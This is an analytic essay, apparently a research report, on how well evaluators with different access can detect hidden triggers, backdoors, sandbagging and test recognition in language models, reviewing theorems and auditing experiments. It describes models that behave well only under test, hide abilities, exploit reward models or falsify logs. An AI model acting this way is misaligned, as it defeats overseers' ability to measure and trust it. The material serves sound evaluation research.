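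To have a chance of 1 − η of meeting at least one trigger, the evaluator needs about ln(1/η)/ε random prompts, or about 30,000 for a 95% chance in this example. Those prompts should include about three triggers, an observed rate of 0.01%, so the model still gets the bottom grade. Srivastava remarks that a simple average of the losses becomes accurate once m is large compared with 1/ε, but that would be true only if δ were equal to ε. As the test grows, the average approaches the rate in the test mix, which is 20 points too low here. To do better, the evaluator has to notice what the three prompts have in common and find out how often people send prompts like them.

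### When the evaluator chooses the prompts

Few evaluators sample blindly. Most follow up anything suspicious, and Srivastava has a separate bound for evaluators who choose each query in light of earlier replies:

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same numbers this comes to about 0.002 percentage points, roughly 2,000 times smaller than the passive bound and too small to affect any grade discussed so far. It is this small because the proof scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so no query is more likely than another to hit one. Users' prompts are no more likely to hit one either, so the expected share of triggers among them is also ε. Srivastava acknowledges this but still claims in the abstract that no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate the risk of such models. For large errors, these two bounds support that claim only when the evaluator samples at random from the test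 mix.

Triggers that are common in use can stay hidden from an evaluator who can try any input only if whoever supplies the inputs in use knows something the evaluator doesn't. Srivastava's cryptographic theorem constructs such a case from a trapdoor one-way function f, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. Each input has two halves of n bits, x and π, and the model misbehaves when f(π) = x. If both halves are random, this happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Someone with the trapdoor can find a π that meets the condition for any x, so every input in use can be a trigger, in which case δ is 1. An evaluator with realistic computing power but no trapdoor has almost no better than an even chance of telling this model from a safe one.

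The theorem also requires that the evaluator cannot compute f. Otherwise they could pick any π, compute f(π) and send the matching pair. Since f has to stay secret, the trapdoor adds little. A long random password would work about as well against an evaluator who sees only replies, and it needs no unproven assumption about hard problems. Either way, requests in real use must contain the secret. That fits sabotage by a small group with a key, or an application that adds the same hidden text to every request, but a fifth of ordinary users will not type a secret string by chance.

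A model that recognises tests is a more plausible threat than one triggered by a password, because nobody has to hand out a secret. Its trigger is any sign that a request is real, which real requests often contain and test prompts rarely do. An evaluator can try to imitate these signs, unlike a password. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem for eval realism*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that black-box alignment tests are reassuring only to the extent that the model cannot reliably tell test inputs from inputs in use. Whether current models can tell them apart is a question for experiment.

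### How far the worst case applies

Srivastava's single-author preprint contains slips. In the proof of a later theorem, Srivastava acknowledges that the first sample size is too small and substitutes another. An extension to triggers that only partly change the model's replies multiplies the adaptive bound by 1 − c. Setting c = 1 should recover the original result, but it makes the bound zero. The passive theorem doesn't depend on either passage, and its proof is short enough to check by hand. Its assumptions limit its use. It concerns the worst pair of models that anyone could construct, and Srivastava says it does not imply that ordinary trained models have such triggers.

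Evaluators also know more than the theorem assumes. They can easily think of conditions to test, such as snow and abusive language. If each of the 1,000 test prompts had just a 1% chance of containing abusive language, the chance that none did would be about one in 23,000, and the bound would fall almost to zero.

A more general kind of prior knowledge limits how much use can differ from the test. Suppose the evaluator can defend the claim that no kind of prompt is more than k times as common in use as in the test. The violation rate in use is then at most k times the test rate. With k = 10, 1,000 clean replies put the rate in use below 3% instead of 0.3%, and a grade of "below 0.1%" takes 30,000 clean replies instead of 3,000.

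A middle grade also needs a lower limit. If no kind of prompt is more than k times more common or k times rarer in use than in the test, the rate in use can lie anywhere from 1/k to k times the test rate. The grade's upper boundary must then be at least k² times its lower one, and testing more prompts does not change that. Even with k = 3, each grade must span at least a factor of nine, which allows about one grade per tenfold range.

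In the example with ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.2, k is 2,000. Mismatches in ordinary behaviour seem much smaller, since nearly all of Sheahan and Carroll's WildChat forecasts were within about a factor of eleven of the rate in use. This is evidence against very large mismatches for the kinds of misbehaviour they looked for, in models from one company, but it provides little evidence about misbehaviour that their judge could not recognise.

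An evaluator who knows how the prompts in use differ from the test prompts can correct for the difference instead of just allowing for it. For example, a model might break the standard on 1% of plain requests and 20% of role-play requests in a test with equal numbers of each. If nine in ten real requests are plain, each plain reply gets a weight of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each role-play reply gets a weight of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The weighted rate is 2.9%, the correct figure for that mix.

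The correction has a price, which Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, measure with the χ² divergence. If w is the weight of a prompt and q its share of the test, the divergence is

χ² = Σ q(w − 1)²,

and the number of replies needed grows in proportion to 1 + χ². In the role-play example χ² is 0.64, so the evaluator needs roughly 1.6 times as many replies as a test on real requests would. With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.2, the weight of a trigger is 2,000 and χ² is about 400. Estimating the rate in use from that test would take about 400 times as many replies, even for an evaluator who knew every weight.

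The saving is greatest when one test has to cover many settings. To estimate the violation rate in each of N unrelated settings to within a margin τ, an evaluator needs a number of replies that grows as N/τ². If the settings overlap, a shared pool of prompts can serve them all. Wu and colleagues give a method for which the number grows only as

(1 + V) · ln(N/η)/τ²,

where η is the accepted chance of error and V is the largest χ² between any setting and the best possible pool. The method assumes that the evaluator knows the mix of prompts in each setting. A hospital or a bank may know that about its own staff's requests, but an outside evaluator of a general chatbot usually doesn't.

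An evaluator can estimate averages over a known mix of inputs without assumptions about the model, but needs such assumptions to claim that the model never fails, or fails on at most a certain number of inputs. Wu and colleagues prove this for small logical circuits, and the condition that triggers failure can be very simple. Suppose the inputs are the numbers with 40 binary digits, about 1.1 trillion of them, and a system fails either on none or on a block of about two million consecutive numbers. An evaluator with 137,000 queries, chosen in any way, cannot reliably tell which is true. The failures would be only two in a million inputs, so they would barely change the failure rate over the whole range, but the system would always fail for a user whose inputs all come from that block.

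The same task becomes easy if the evaluator knows enough about the system's structure. Suppose the evaluator knows that a system can only compute whether a fixed set of the input's digits contains an odd or even number of ones. If the system uses the wrong digits, it is wrong on exactly half of all inputs, and a few random queries will expose the error. Wu and colleagues expect their impossibility result to extend to neural networks, though they have not proved it. An evaluator who argues that a language model must behave alike on similar prompts is assuming some structure of this kind and should state it.

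### What deeper access would add

Srivastava contrasts the limits on querying with a white-box evaluator who has a probe, a detector that reads the model's internals and labels each input as a trigger or not. If the probe correctly labels a share α₁ of triggers and a share α₀ of other inputs, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. To estimate the risk in use to within τ, with a chance of error of at most η, it is enough to have

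m ≥ (18/(γ²τ²)) · ln(12/η)

samples from real use, and as many from the test.

This comparison mixes two advantages, because the white-box evaluator has both access to the model's internals and samples from real use, and the other evaluators have neither. For a margin of five points, 95% confidence and a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, the formula gives about 62,000 samples from each source. An evaluator with no probe who could run the model on real requests and judge the replies would need only about 740, by an inequality that Srivastava also uses. The formula gives a sufficient number, not the smallest one, so the evaluator with the probe may need fewer. Still, the theorem does not show that looking inside the model helps, because the samples from real use are enough by themselves. The theorem also assumes that the probe's accuracy is known on triggers that the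 evaluator may never have seen.

Reading the weights can fail for a different reason. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company builds in a check for a digital signature, which anyone with the right formula can verify but only the holder of a private key can produce. It can then sell a service that changes the last few digits of the requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan. Without the key, nobody with realistic computing power can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, and seeing doctored applications doesn't help anyone make new ones.

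That construction works for any classifier, but it is undetectable only to someone who can query the model and not inspect it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for two kinds of network that draw their internal features at random. If the company follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, no efficient method can tell the result from a clean network, even with the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Both kinds of network are much simpler than a language model, and the paper leaves other training methods as an open question.

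For an evaluator worried about a dishonest developer, these results make access to the training process more valuable than access to the finished weights. The evaluator could supply the random numbers used in training, or the developer could prove that it sampled them honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such proofs take far more computing than the training itself and work only where the training procedure is standard. A client who also relies on the developer's expertise has no agreed procedure to check against. A few rounds of further training don't reliably remove the backdoor, because the signature version survives them. Adding random noise to each input can disable it, but only if the client knows roughly how large the changes to doctored inputs are.

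A backdoor of this kind hardly affects a violation-rate grade, because the inputs that trigger it almost never occur by chance and the rate among ordinary users is therefore close to the rate measured in the test. But the backdoor does invalidate a grade for resistance to attackers who might hold the key.

A model can also change after the test. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that two models can give the same replies to every possible query and still behave differently after one benign training update. The proof inserts a matrix and its inverse into the network. They cancel out, so the replies stay the same, but further training can affect the altered network differently. In experiments, adversarial training produced a model that became misaligned after a single benign update. The paper does not claim that this happens in ordinary training, so it is more a reason to date a grade and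 retest after an update than to distrust the grade when it is issued.

Query access looks more useful when the alternative is a file of old records. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studies programs that predict the chance of an event, such as a patient surviving for five years. A program is good if a medical board can't distinguish patients' real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the program's predictions. The board may see only patients and outcomes, or it may also see the predictions for those patients. With more access, it can query the program about any patient or read the code.

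A program that satisfies a board without query access can be fairly small. If the board's method of analysis has size s and the program must keep the board's advantage to τ, a size proportional to s/τ² is enough. If the board can make q queries, the best construction in the paper has size s · q^(O(1/τ²)), with 1/τ² in the exponent. Dwork and colleagues prove that, under plausible assumptions about computational hardness, no construction can avoid a steep increase. Passing an audit with queries is therefore much more demanding than passing one based on records, and Dwork and colleagues use this to argue that auditors should be able to query the algorithm.

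Srivastava matches passive, adaptive and white-box evaluators to the upper three of these access levels, but the match is loose. Even the board with the least access sees outcomes for real patients, while the evaluators in Srivastava's query bounds see nothing from real use. The result also concerns the accuracy of predictions, not harmful replies. It still implies that a regulator who has only a developer's past test results would gain from being able to send its own prompts.

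### Grades for a named mix of prompts

None of these theorems undermines a grade that applies to a stated mix of prompts. Even if the model has triggers, a backdoor or the ability to recognise a test, its violation rate on that mix is still what the evaluator measured, within the usual margin of error.

The evaluator has to draw the test prompts from a much larger pool and keep them private. If a developer trains a model on published test prompts, the grade may be accurate for those prompts and wrong for the pool they came from. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* points out that a developer can train a fragile model this way to pass any fixed benchmark, yet the model still becomes misaligned after an update.

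Separate grades for plain requests, role-play, abusive language and long conversations are more useful than one grade for a mix of them, because a buyer who knows what its users send can weight the grades accordingly. A grade for general use also needs a defensible value of k, and its boundaries must be at least k² apart. Without that value, an evaluator with 1,000 clean replies can still report a violation rate below 0.3% for prompts from the tested pool. That is true of both the safe model and the one with triggers, but the evaluator has no basis for giving either a grade for general use.

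## Experiments that compare auditors with different access

Experimenters can measure how often auditors mistake a model with a hidden fault for a safe one, because they create the fault themselves. They plant a behaviour in a model or hide one of its abilities, give the model to auditors who don't know what is there, and compare how well auditors with different access perform. The auditors may be teams of people or AI agents.

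Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model, the program that scores replies during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this. Three found the hidden objective, and the fourth, which had only API access, did not. The result suggests that deeper access helps, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, and no team can repeat the audit once it knows the answer.

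In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI investigator, which can repeat an audit as often as the researchers like. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that describe it. The researchers then trained all the models, using a weaker or stronger form of training, not to confess when asked.

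### What chat alone finds

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model at length and then makes ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeds if any of the ten is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. Some of the results follow.

| What the investigator had | Access it needs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Output access | 35.5% |
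| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | Output access | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes activations towards honesty | Model internals | 22.3% |
| Chat and many replies whose opening words a helper model wrote | Control over the start of the reply | 51.6% |
| Chat and many samples of what the model expects a user to write | Control over the chat format | 53.2% |
| Chat and many continuations of plain text | Control over the chat format | 58.0% |

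Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the investigator does best with black-box tools, and the last three tools do not need access to the model's internals. But an ordinary customer could not use all of them, because two require removing the format that a commercial service puts around every message, and only some services let a customer write the start of a reply. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) also uses "black-box" in this broad sense. The first two rows represent an evaluator with output access, and about one run in three succeeded in those rows.

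The 58% average also depends on how the researchers made the models. Continuing plain text worked in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups that had learned from documents, probably because the tool matches the format of their training. All four groups are the same size, so the two that had learned from conversations must have averaged about 31%. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

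Tools that read or alter activations helped mainly on the easiest group, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained more strongly against confessing, the investigator's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower with these tools than with chat alone. The tool that pushed models towards honesty did worst overall. It often led models to admit to misbehaviour they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads.

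Results varied widely between behaviours. Chat alone reliably exposed flattery, because flattery appears in ordinary replies. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to particular laws. In the easiest version, chat alone exposed this scepticism in one run of 16. A tool that breaks activations down into readable features raised that to eight, while the tools that continue plain text or write the start of the reply each reached 15. Other models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the tools that use internals helped the investigator find this behaviour, but sampling the user's side of the conversation exposed it in 14 or 15 runs of 16.

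Cywiński and colleagues found a similar pattern with models that use a fact but deny knowing it. For example, one model gave advice suited to a woman but said it had no information about the user's gender. Writing the start of the model's reply was among the most effective methods in every setting. Methods that read the model's internals also helped, but less. The task was easier than a real audit because the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for and, in the gender case, had only two answers to choose from.

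Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, later achieved a higher success rate on the AuditBench models with a method that needs the weights. They trained several hundred variants of the base model to have known behaviours, then trained a small add-on that makes such variants describe their own behaviour. With the add-on, the investigator succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best existing white-box tool. But the add-on's rate is only one point above the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report.

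The add-on helped more clearly on a copy of the model with the hidden objective. In its answers to 100 general questions, the copy disclosed two of its 52 planted behaviours without the add-on and 16 with it. It never disclosed that its aim was to score well with the reward model, so an evaluator would have learned about many of the behaviours but not their common cause.

At these success rates, a clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose that one in five models has a hidden behaviour of this kind and that the audit never flags a model without one. If an audit by chat alone finds nothing, the chance that the model has such a behaviour falls from 20% to about 14%. With the best tool in the table, it falls to about 10%. Repeating the audit would help with behaviours that the investigator finds only occasionally, but after 16 runs an evaluator without the answer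 key would have 160 guesses to sort through. The assumption of no false alarms is also generous. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model without one.

### Small models that an auditor can query thoroughly

Auditors with output access do far better when the model is simple. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict the outcome of a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. They made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had a sudden jump in risk with no medical reason. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audited all 32 models three times. It could run calculations and query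 the models' predictions, but it had no information about which ones were flawed.

The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result amounts to 23 of 24 flaws found, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate. One flaw changed the prediction for only 1% of patients, yet all three runs on that model found it. A random sample of 50 patients would have a 61% chance of including nobody affected, but an auditor who can choose the inputs can vary one fact at a time. That is feasible with 25 named inputs and a numerical prediction for every query, but much less so with a language model, which accepts any text.

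Seeing the weights barely improved the auditor's descriptions of the models. Liu and Yang measured how well each description reproduced its model's predictions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They audited two neural networks both ways, and the average score was 0.951 with the weights visible and 0.947 from queries alone. They also wrote a program to look for the three kinds of flaw. It found all 24 without using a language model, although it was given a list of established risk factors.

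False alarms were the main weakness. The auditor reported 1,132 problems, and 60% of the 1,089 that a program could check failed the test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failures were real effects that were too small to pass, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model at all. The auditor listed an average of 17.3 problems for the clean models and 10.0 for the flawed ones, so grading by the number of reported problems would have rated the clean models as worse.

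The evaluator can deal with much of this without deeper access by using queries to check each report before counting it towards a grade. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw was first on the list. But on the clean models, the first item passed the check in only six of 24 runs, so an item's position is weak evidence when nobody knows whether the model has a flaw.

The auditor missed only one flaw, the smallest of the eight reversals. It reversed an effect of 0.29 on the model's internal risk scale, while the others reversed effects of 0.44 to 1.75. For models like these, an auditor might therefore be able to justify the finding "no reversed risk factor above 0.44", but not "no reversed risk factor". Even the narrower finding covers only flaws that the auditor knew to look for, since the prompt named all three kinds.

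### False alarms in the search for hidden ability

A hidden ability is harder to find than a strange behaviour, because its only sign is failure, and models fail for many ordinary reasons. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), researchers mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute had a red team prepare five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning that they scored lower on some tests than they could have, by at least ten percentage points on at least one test. The other three were benign, though two had harmless quirks. A blue team of three or four people had to say which models were sandbagging.

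In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to look for signs of deception in the models' activations. It classified one of the five models correctly. It caught one sandbagger, Oak, but declared the other, Cedar, the only model fit to deploy. It also accused all three benign models, giving each a probability of more than 90% of being a sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence because the rules required at least 90% for a winning accusation.

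These accusations came mostly from reading outputs. The team tried many prompts on each model and looked for one that raised its score by a suspicious amount, but some apparently unrelated prompts helped benign models as much as sandbaggers. Different benign models responded to different prompts, so the team's small trusted model was a poor baseline for comparison. One of the accused models, Yew, was in effect a copy of that trusted model. The team expected Yew to be more capable and treated Yew's ordinary mistakes as suspicious.

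Output-only methods had worked better in a trial game, where the red team had made little effort to defeat them. In 40 person-hours, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the three benign models. An evaluator's success rate on easy cases is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on models that someone has carefully prepared to defeat its methods.

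The probes gave clearly raised readings on Cedar across many tests, and they would have improved the first-phase result if the team had trusted them enough to act on them. The team had good reason to doubt them, because they also reacted to harmless quirks in one of the benign models and didn't work on Oak at all. A second benign model looked suspicious only because the team compared its readings with a small set of ordinary chats, and the difference disappeared when the team later used a larger set.

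In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and was allowed to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question raised its scores sharply, and the team identified it as a sandbagger. The team also cleared a benign model it had earlier accused. But it lost confidence in its correct accusation of Oak, and ended up classifying two of the five models correctly. Training Oak on the one test where it was sandbagging would have raised its score by about 35 points, but the team ran out of time to do this.

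Training caused false alarms too. A benign model gained ten points on a test of advanced science questions, so the team continued to accuse it. The trusted model gained ten points on another test, although everyone knew it was not sandbagging. After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried adding random noise to the two sandbaggers' weights. At the best noise level, scores rose by an average of 9% on the tests where the models were sandbagging and 4% on the others, a gap too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger.

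With only five models, these results are weak statistical evidence about any method. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at most one of the five right 19% of the time, and at most two right half the time. The games are better evidence that a careful team can fail than of how often it will fail.

Shenoy and colleagues later applied their add-on to both sandbaggers. It produced claims of sandbagging in 33.0% of replies, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models with other planted behaviours. If one model in ten is a sandbagger, a single such reply raises the probability from 10% to about 19%. Each further reply from the same model would add less evidence, because the replies are not independent. The test covered only two sandbaggers, and the add-on did not correctly describe what either was doing. It gives an evaluator a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't measure how much ability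 a model is hiding.

### Tests that alter the model

To grade a capability, an evaluator only has to bring it out, not explain why the model underperforms. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct answer fully restored both sandbaggers' performance on the test in question, even though the same method could not reliably tell sandbaggers from benign models. They note that this agrees with earlier work on models with hidden abilities, including Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues' *The Elicitation Game* (2025), where training on a few examples was also effective.

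Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests recovered hidden abilities in the experiments of Hofstätter and colleagues but raised no scores in the sandbagging games. Taylor and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers often used training examples much closer to the tests. An evaluator who has tried one kind of training therefore can't assume that another would have given the same result.

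In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the largest comparison of prompts with changes to the model. They started with Llama 3 8B, which correctly answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. They used eight published methods to make the model "unlearn" this knowledge and saved versions at different stages. With one model from another group, they had 65 in all. They tried to recover the knowledge from each using five methods that search for effective inputs and six that alter the weights or activations.

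On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of the five input methods. The gap was often large. One unlearned model scored 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The best input method raised its score to 28%, and the best alteration to the model raised it to 66%. Output access alone would have been even less effective than this comparison suggests, because two of the five input methods used the model's gradients and a third used its word probabilities.

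Biology learned during fine-tuning probably explains little of the 40-point gain in the unlearned model, because the best alteration raised the original Llama model's score by only one point, to 71%. The best input method did better on the original model, reaching 75%. Deeper access helped most where training had suppressed an ability, and added nothing beyond input methods where the ability was already visible.

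In other cases, an evaluator who treats every gain from fine-tuning as hidden ability would overestimate the model. Oak's score on its sandbagged test rose by about 35 points after training on one correct answer, but its real shortfall was only 13 points. In noughts and crosses, the same kind of training raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same moves and the models could repeat the winning sequence.

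Che and colleagues also tested whether altering a model can predict how well inputs that an evaluator has not thought of will work. The UK AI Security Institute supplied an input method that most of the researchers could not see. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much as this method on 60 of the 65 models and less on the other five. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what future prompts could achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit.

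A second analysis predicted each model's worst result under the input methods. With four predictors drawn only from other input methods, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77. It rose to 0.83 when the predictors could include alterations, a modest improvement from about 59% of the variation explained to about 69%. All 65 models came from the same small base model, so the figures may differ for models built from other base models.

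Fine-tuning may also help auditors find behaviours that appear only under certain conditions. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that trains a few of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples. In controlled tests, the method brought out planted behaviours even though the auditor did not know what triggered them. The work does not yet show whether the method is better than other auditing methods.

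### What planted behaviours say about ordinary models

Failures in these experiments are easier to interpret than successes. If an auditor misses a behaviour that the experimenters know is present, the auditor's method can't rule out that kind of behaviour in general, whereas a success may only mean that the behaviour was easy to find. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes this point about hidden abilities. An auditor's success shows more about the model than about the method when almost any pressure makes the model reveal its ability.

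Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find because researchers add them in a short burst of narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and readable part of a model. Behaviours that emerge gradually over long training could be more diffuse. Shenoy and colleagues tested something close to this by planting two behaviours in the base model before training the add-on. Only 8% and 10% of replies then described those behaviours, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviours were planted later. An evaluator of a commercial model usually faces the harder case, because no earlier version is known to be free of the behaviour.

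But the experiments may also exaggerate how hard sandbagging is to detect. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about when to do it. A model that had to work this out might reveal its plan in its reasoning trace, which an evaluator with deeper access could read. Taylor and colleagues think current models probably couldn't reliably hide sandbagging without special training, though they say they can't give strong assurances. Few of these comparisons address the separate problem of a model that behaves well because it recognises a test.

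Planting a behaviour can also damage the model, and then a low score may reflect lost ability instead of hidden ability. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether the altered model is still as capable as the original. Six earlier studies in its comparison, including those by Marks and colleagues and by Cywiński and colleagues, measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but only one explicitly reported whether the model had kept its knowledge. The sandbagging games avoid this problem because the red team had to show that each sandbagger could still do better.

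These success rates do not apply directly to commercial models. AuditBench uses one main base model and a fairly small investigator, and a stronger investigator might find more through the same chat window. The rates also do not measure how common hidden behaviours are, because the experimenters decided how many to plant. They are most useful for comparing methods, though the comparisons also depend on how the researchers trained the models.

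### Floors, ceilings and effort

For capability grades, these experiments mainly show that the result depends heavily on elicitation. In a preliminary study in the AILuminate paper, prompt effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five optimisation steps. On AuditBench, the tool that continues plain text made no difference when the investigator operated it alone, and agents left it unused in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When a helper model generated varied inputs for the tool, success rose to 58.0% with the same model being audited.

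The evaluator's access changes the grades models get on a five-grade scale for the biology test, with boundaries at 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. If the evaluator uses the best input method, the most successful version from each of the eight unlearning methods gets one of the two lowest grades. If the evaluator can alter the models, six of the eight get the top grade, one gets the second-highest and one gets the second-lowest. The difference ranges from one grade to four depending on the model, so an evaluator who has only prompts can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin.

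The prompt-based scores are still valid minimums, so a model that answers 38% of the questions correctly is at least in the second grade. To claim that it is no higher, the evaluator needs a separate argument about elicitation. If the evaluator can show that they searched a hosted model harder than attackers could, that would put an upper bound on what attackers can get from the service, but not on what the model knows.

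If further effort no longer raises a model's score, that is useful evidence, but only about the kind of effort tried. Five different input methods left one model that had undergone unlearning at 28% or below, but fine-tuning raised it to 66%. An evaluator could make a more convincing argument by showing that its methods recover a known ability from a similar model in which someone has suppressed it. With output access alone, an evaluator can run that check only if somebody else supplies the suppressed model. Otherwise, the evaluator can defend at most the claim that the model it tested is "at least this capable", together with an account of what it tried.

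## Experiments on models that recognise a test

The auditing experiments compared how much different auditors could find in the same model. Most did not test whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the test. If it did, extra prompts would only measure its behaviour under test more precisely, not its behaviour in real use, as with the triggers in Srivastava's theorem. The size of the error depends on the model's ability to tell tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and on how much its behaviour changes when it suspects a test.

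Researchers measure whether a model recognises a test by asking it, reading its reasoning traces or probing its activations. To measure how that recognition affects behaviour, they change whether the model believes it is being tested and observe what it does.

| Method | Access it needs | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model whether a transcript is a test | Output access | Probably an upper limit on awareness, if the model answers honestly |
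| Look for mentions of testing in its reasoning | Reasoning traces | A lower limit on awareness |
| Read its activations | Model internals | An estimate of uncertain accuracy |
| Edit its reasoning or steer its activations | Control over traces or internals | The effect of the belief on behaviour |
| Rewrite the prompt to look more or less like a test | Output access | The same effect, mixed with other effects of the new wording |

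### Asking the model

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether somebody needed the answer or only wanted to score it. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers calculated each model's AUROC, the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large companies did better than its predecessors.

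Asking a model whether it is being tested can itself make the model suspicious. If the suspicion raises every transcript's score equally, their order and the AUROC stay the same, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may affect ambiguous transcripts more. They treat the result as an upper limit on unprompted recognition because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That limit might not hold for a model that conceals its awareness, and nobody has tested for that.

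An outside evaluator can run this measurement, but the scores depend on the choice of questions and the source of the real transcripts. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Every model tested rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and which model wrote the conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. An evaluator who ignores the source could rank two models' awareness in the wrong order.

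Williams and colleagues found a much clearer separation between tests and real use when they asked GPT-5.2 about its own conversations. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from six kinds of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The cues were often crude, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

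On these figures, a model that misbehaved only when it classified a conversation as real could do so in 94.6% of real conversations but at most 1.1% of test ones, at least an 85-fold difference. No experiment described here found an effect that large. Models recognise tests far more reliably than they change their behaviour in response, so a high awareness score alone is a poor estimate of how wrong a grade is.

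### Reading reasoning and activations

Models sometimes mention in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. An evaluator who sees only outputs would miss this unless the final reply also mentioned it. Counting these mentions can mislead even an evaluator who can read the reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests in 45.5% of cases when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who only read the reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen by four fifths, although recognition when asked had more than tripled.

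A model can become more likely to say that it is being tested even if nobody trains it to. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen of Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, follows OpenAI's o3 model through a stage of training to improve its abilities. The training included no alignment tasks, but the share of replies to alignment tests in which the model reasoned that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The paper also measures "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about hidden grading or monitoring. In one test, which tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% late in that stage to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had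 stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader, and an outside evaluator would see only the released model's 0.7% rate of misaligned actions.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports test awareness that the model did not mention. Anthropic used a tool to turn the model's activations into short plain-language descriptions, which a judge model checked for signs of test awareness. The judge found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and awareness in 7.6%. Apollo Research splits the 7.6% into 6.5% unspoken and 0.8% spoken awareness in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026). The remaining 0.3% are probably turns with both.

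These percentages, including the 6.5%, count single turns by the model in automated audits, after Anthropic had removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing. When Anthropic instead counted conversation branches, each of which the model sees as a separate conversation, 28.7% had some unspoken awareness of the test. That figure is more relevant to a grade for conduct, because a suspicion early in a conversation can affect everything after it. In 465 real coding sessions at Anthropic, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed unspoken awareness, though ordinary coding rarely involves stakes as high as those in the audits.

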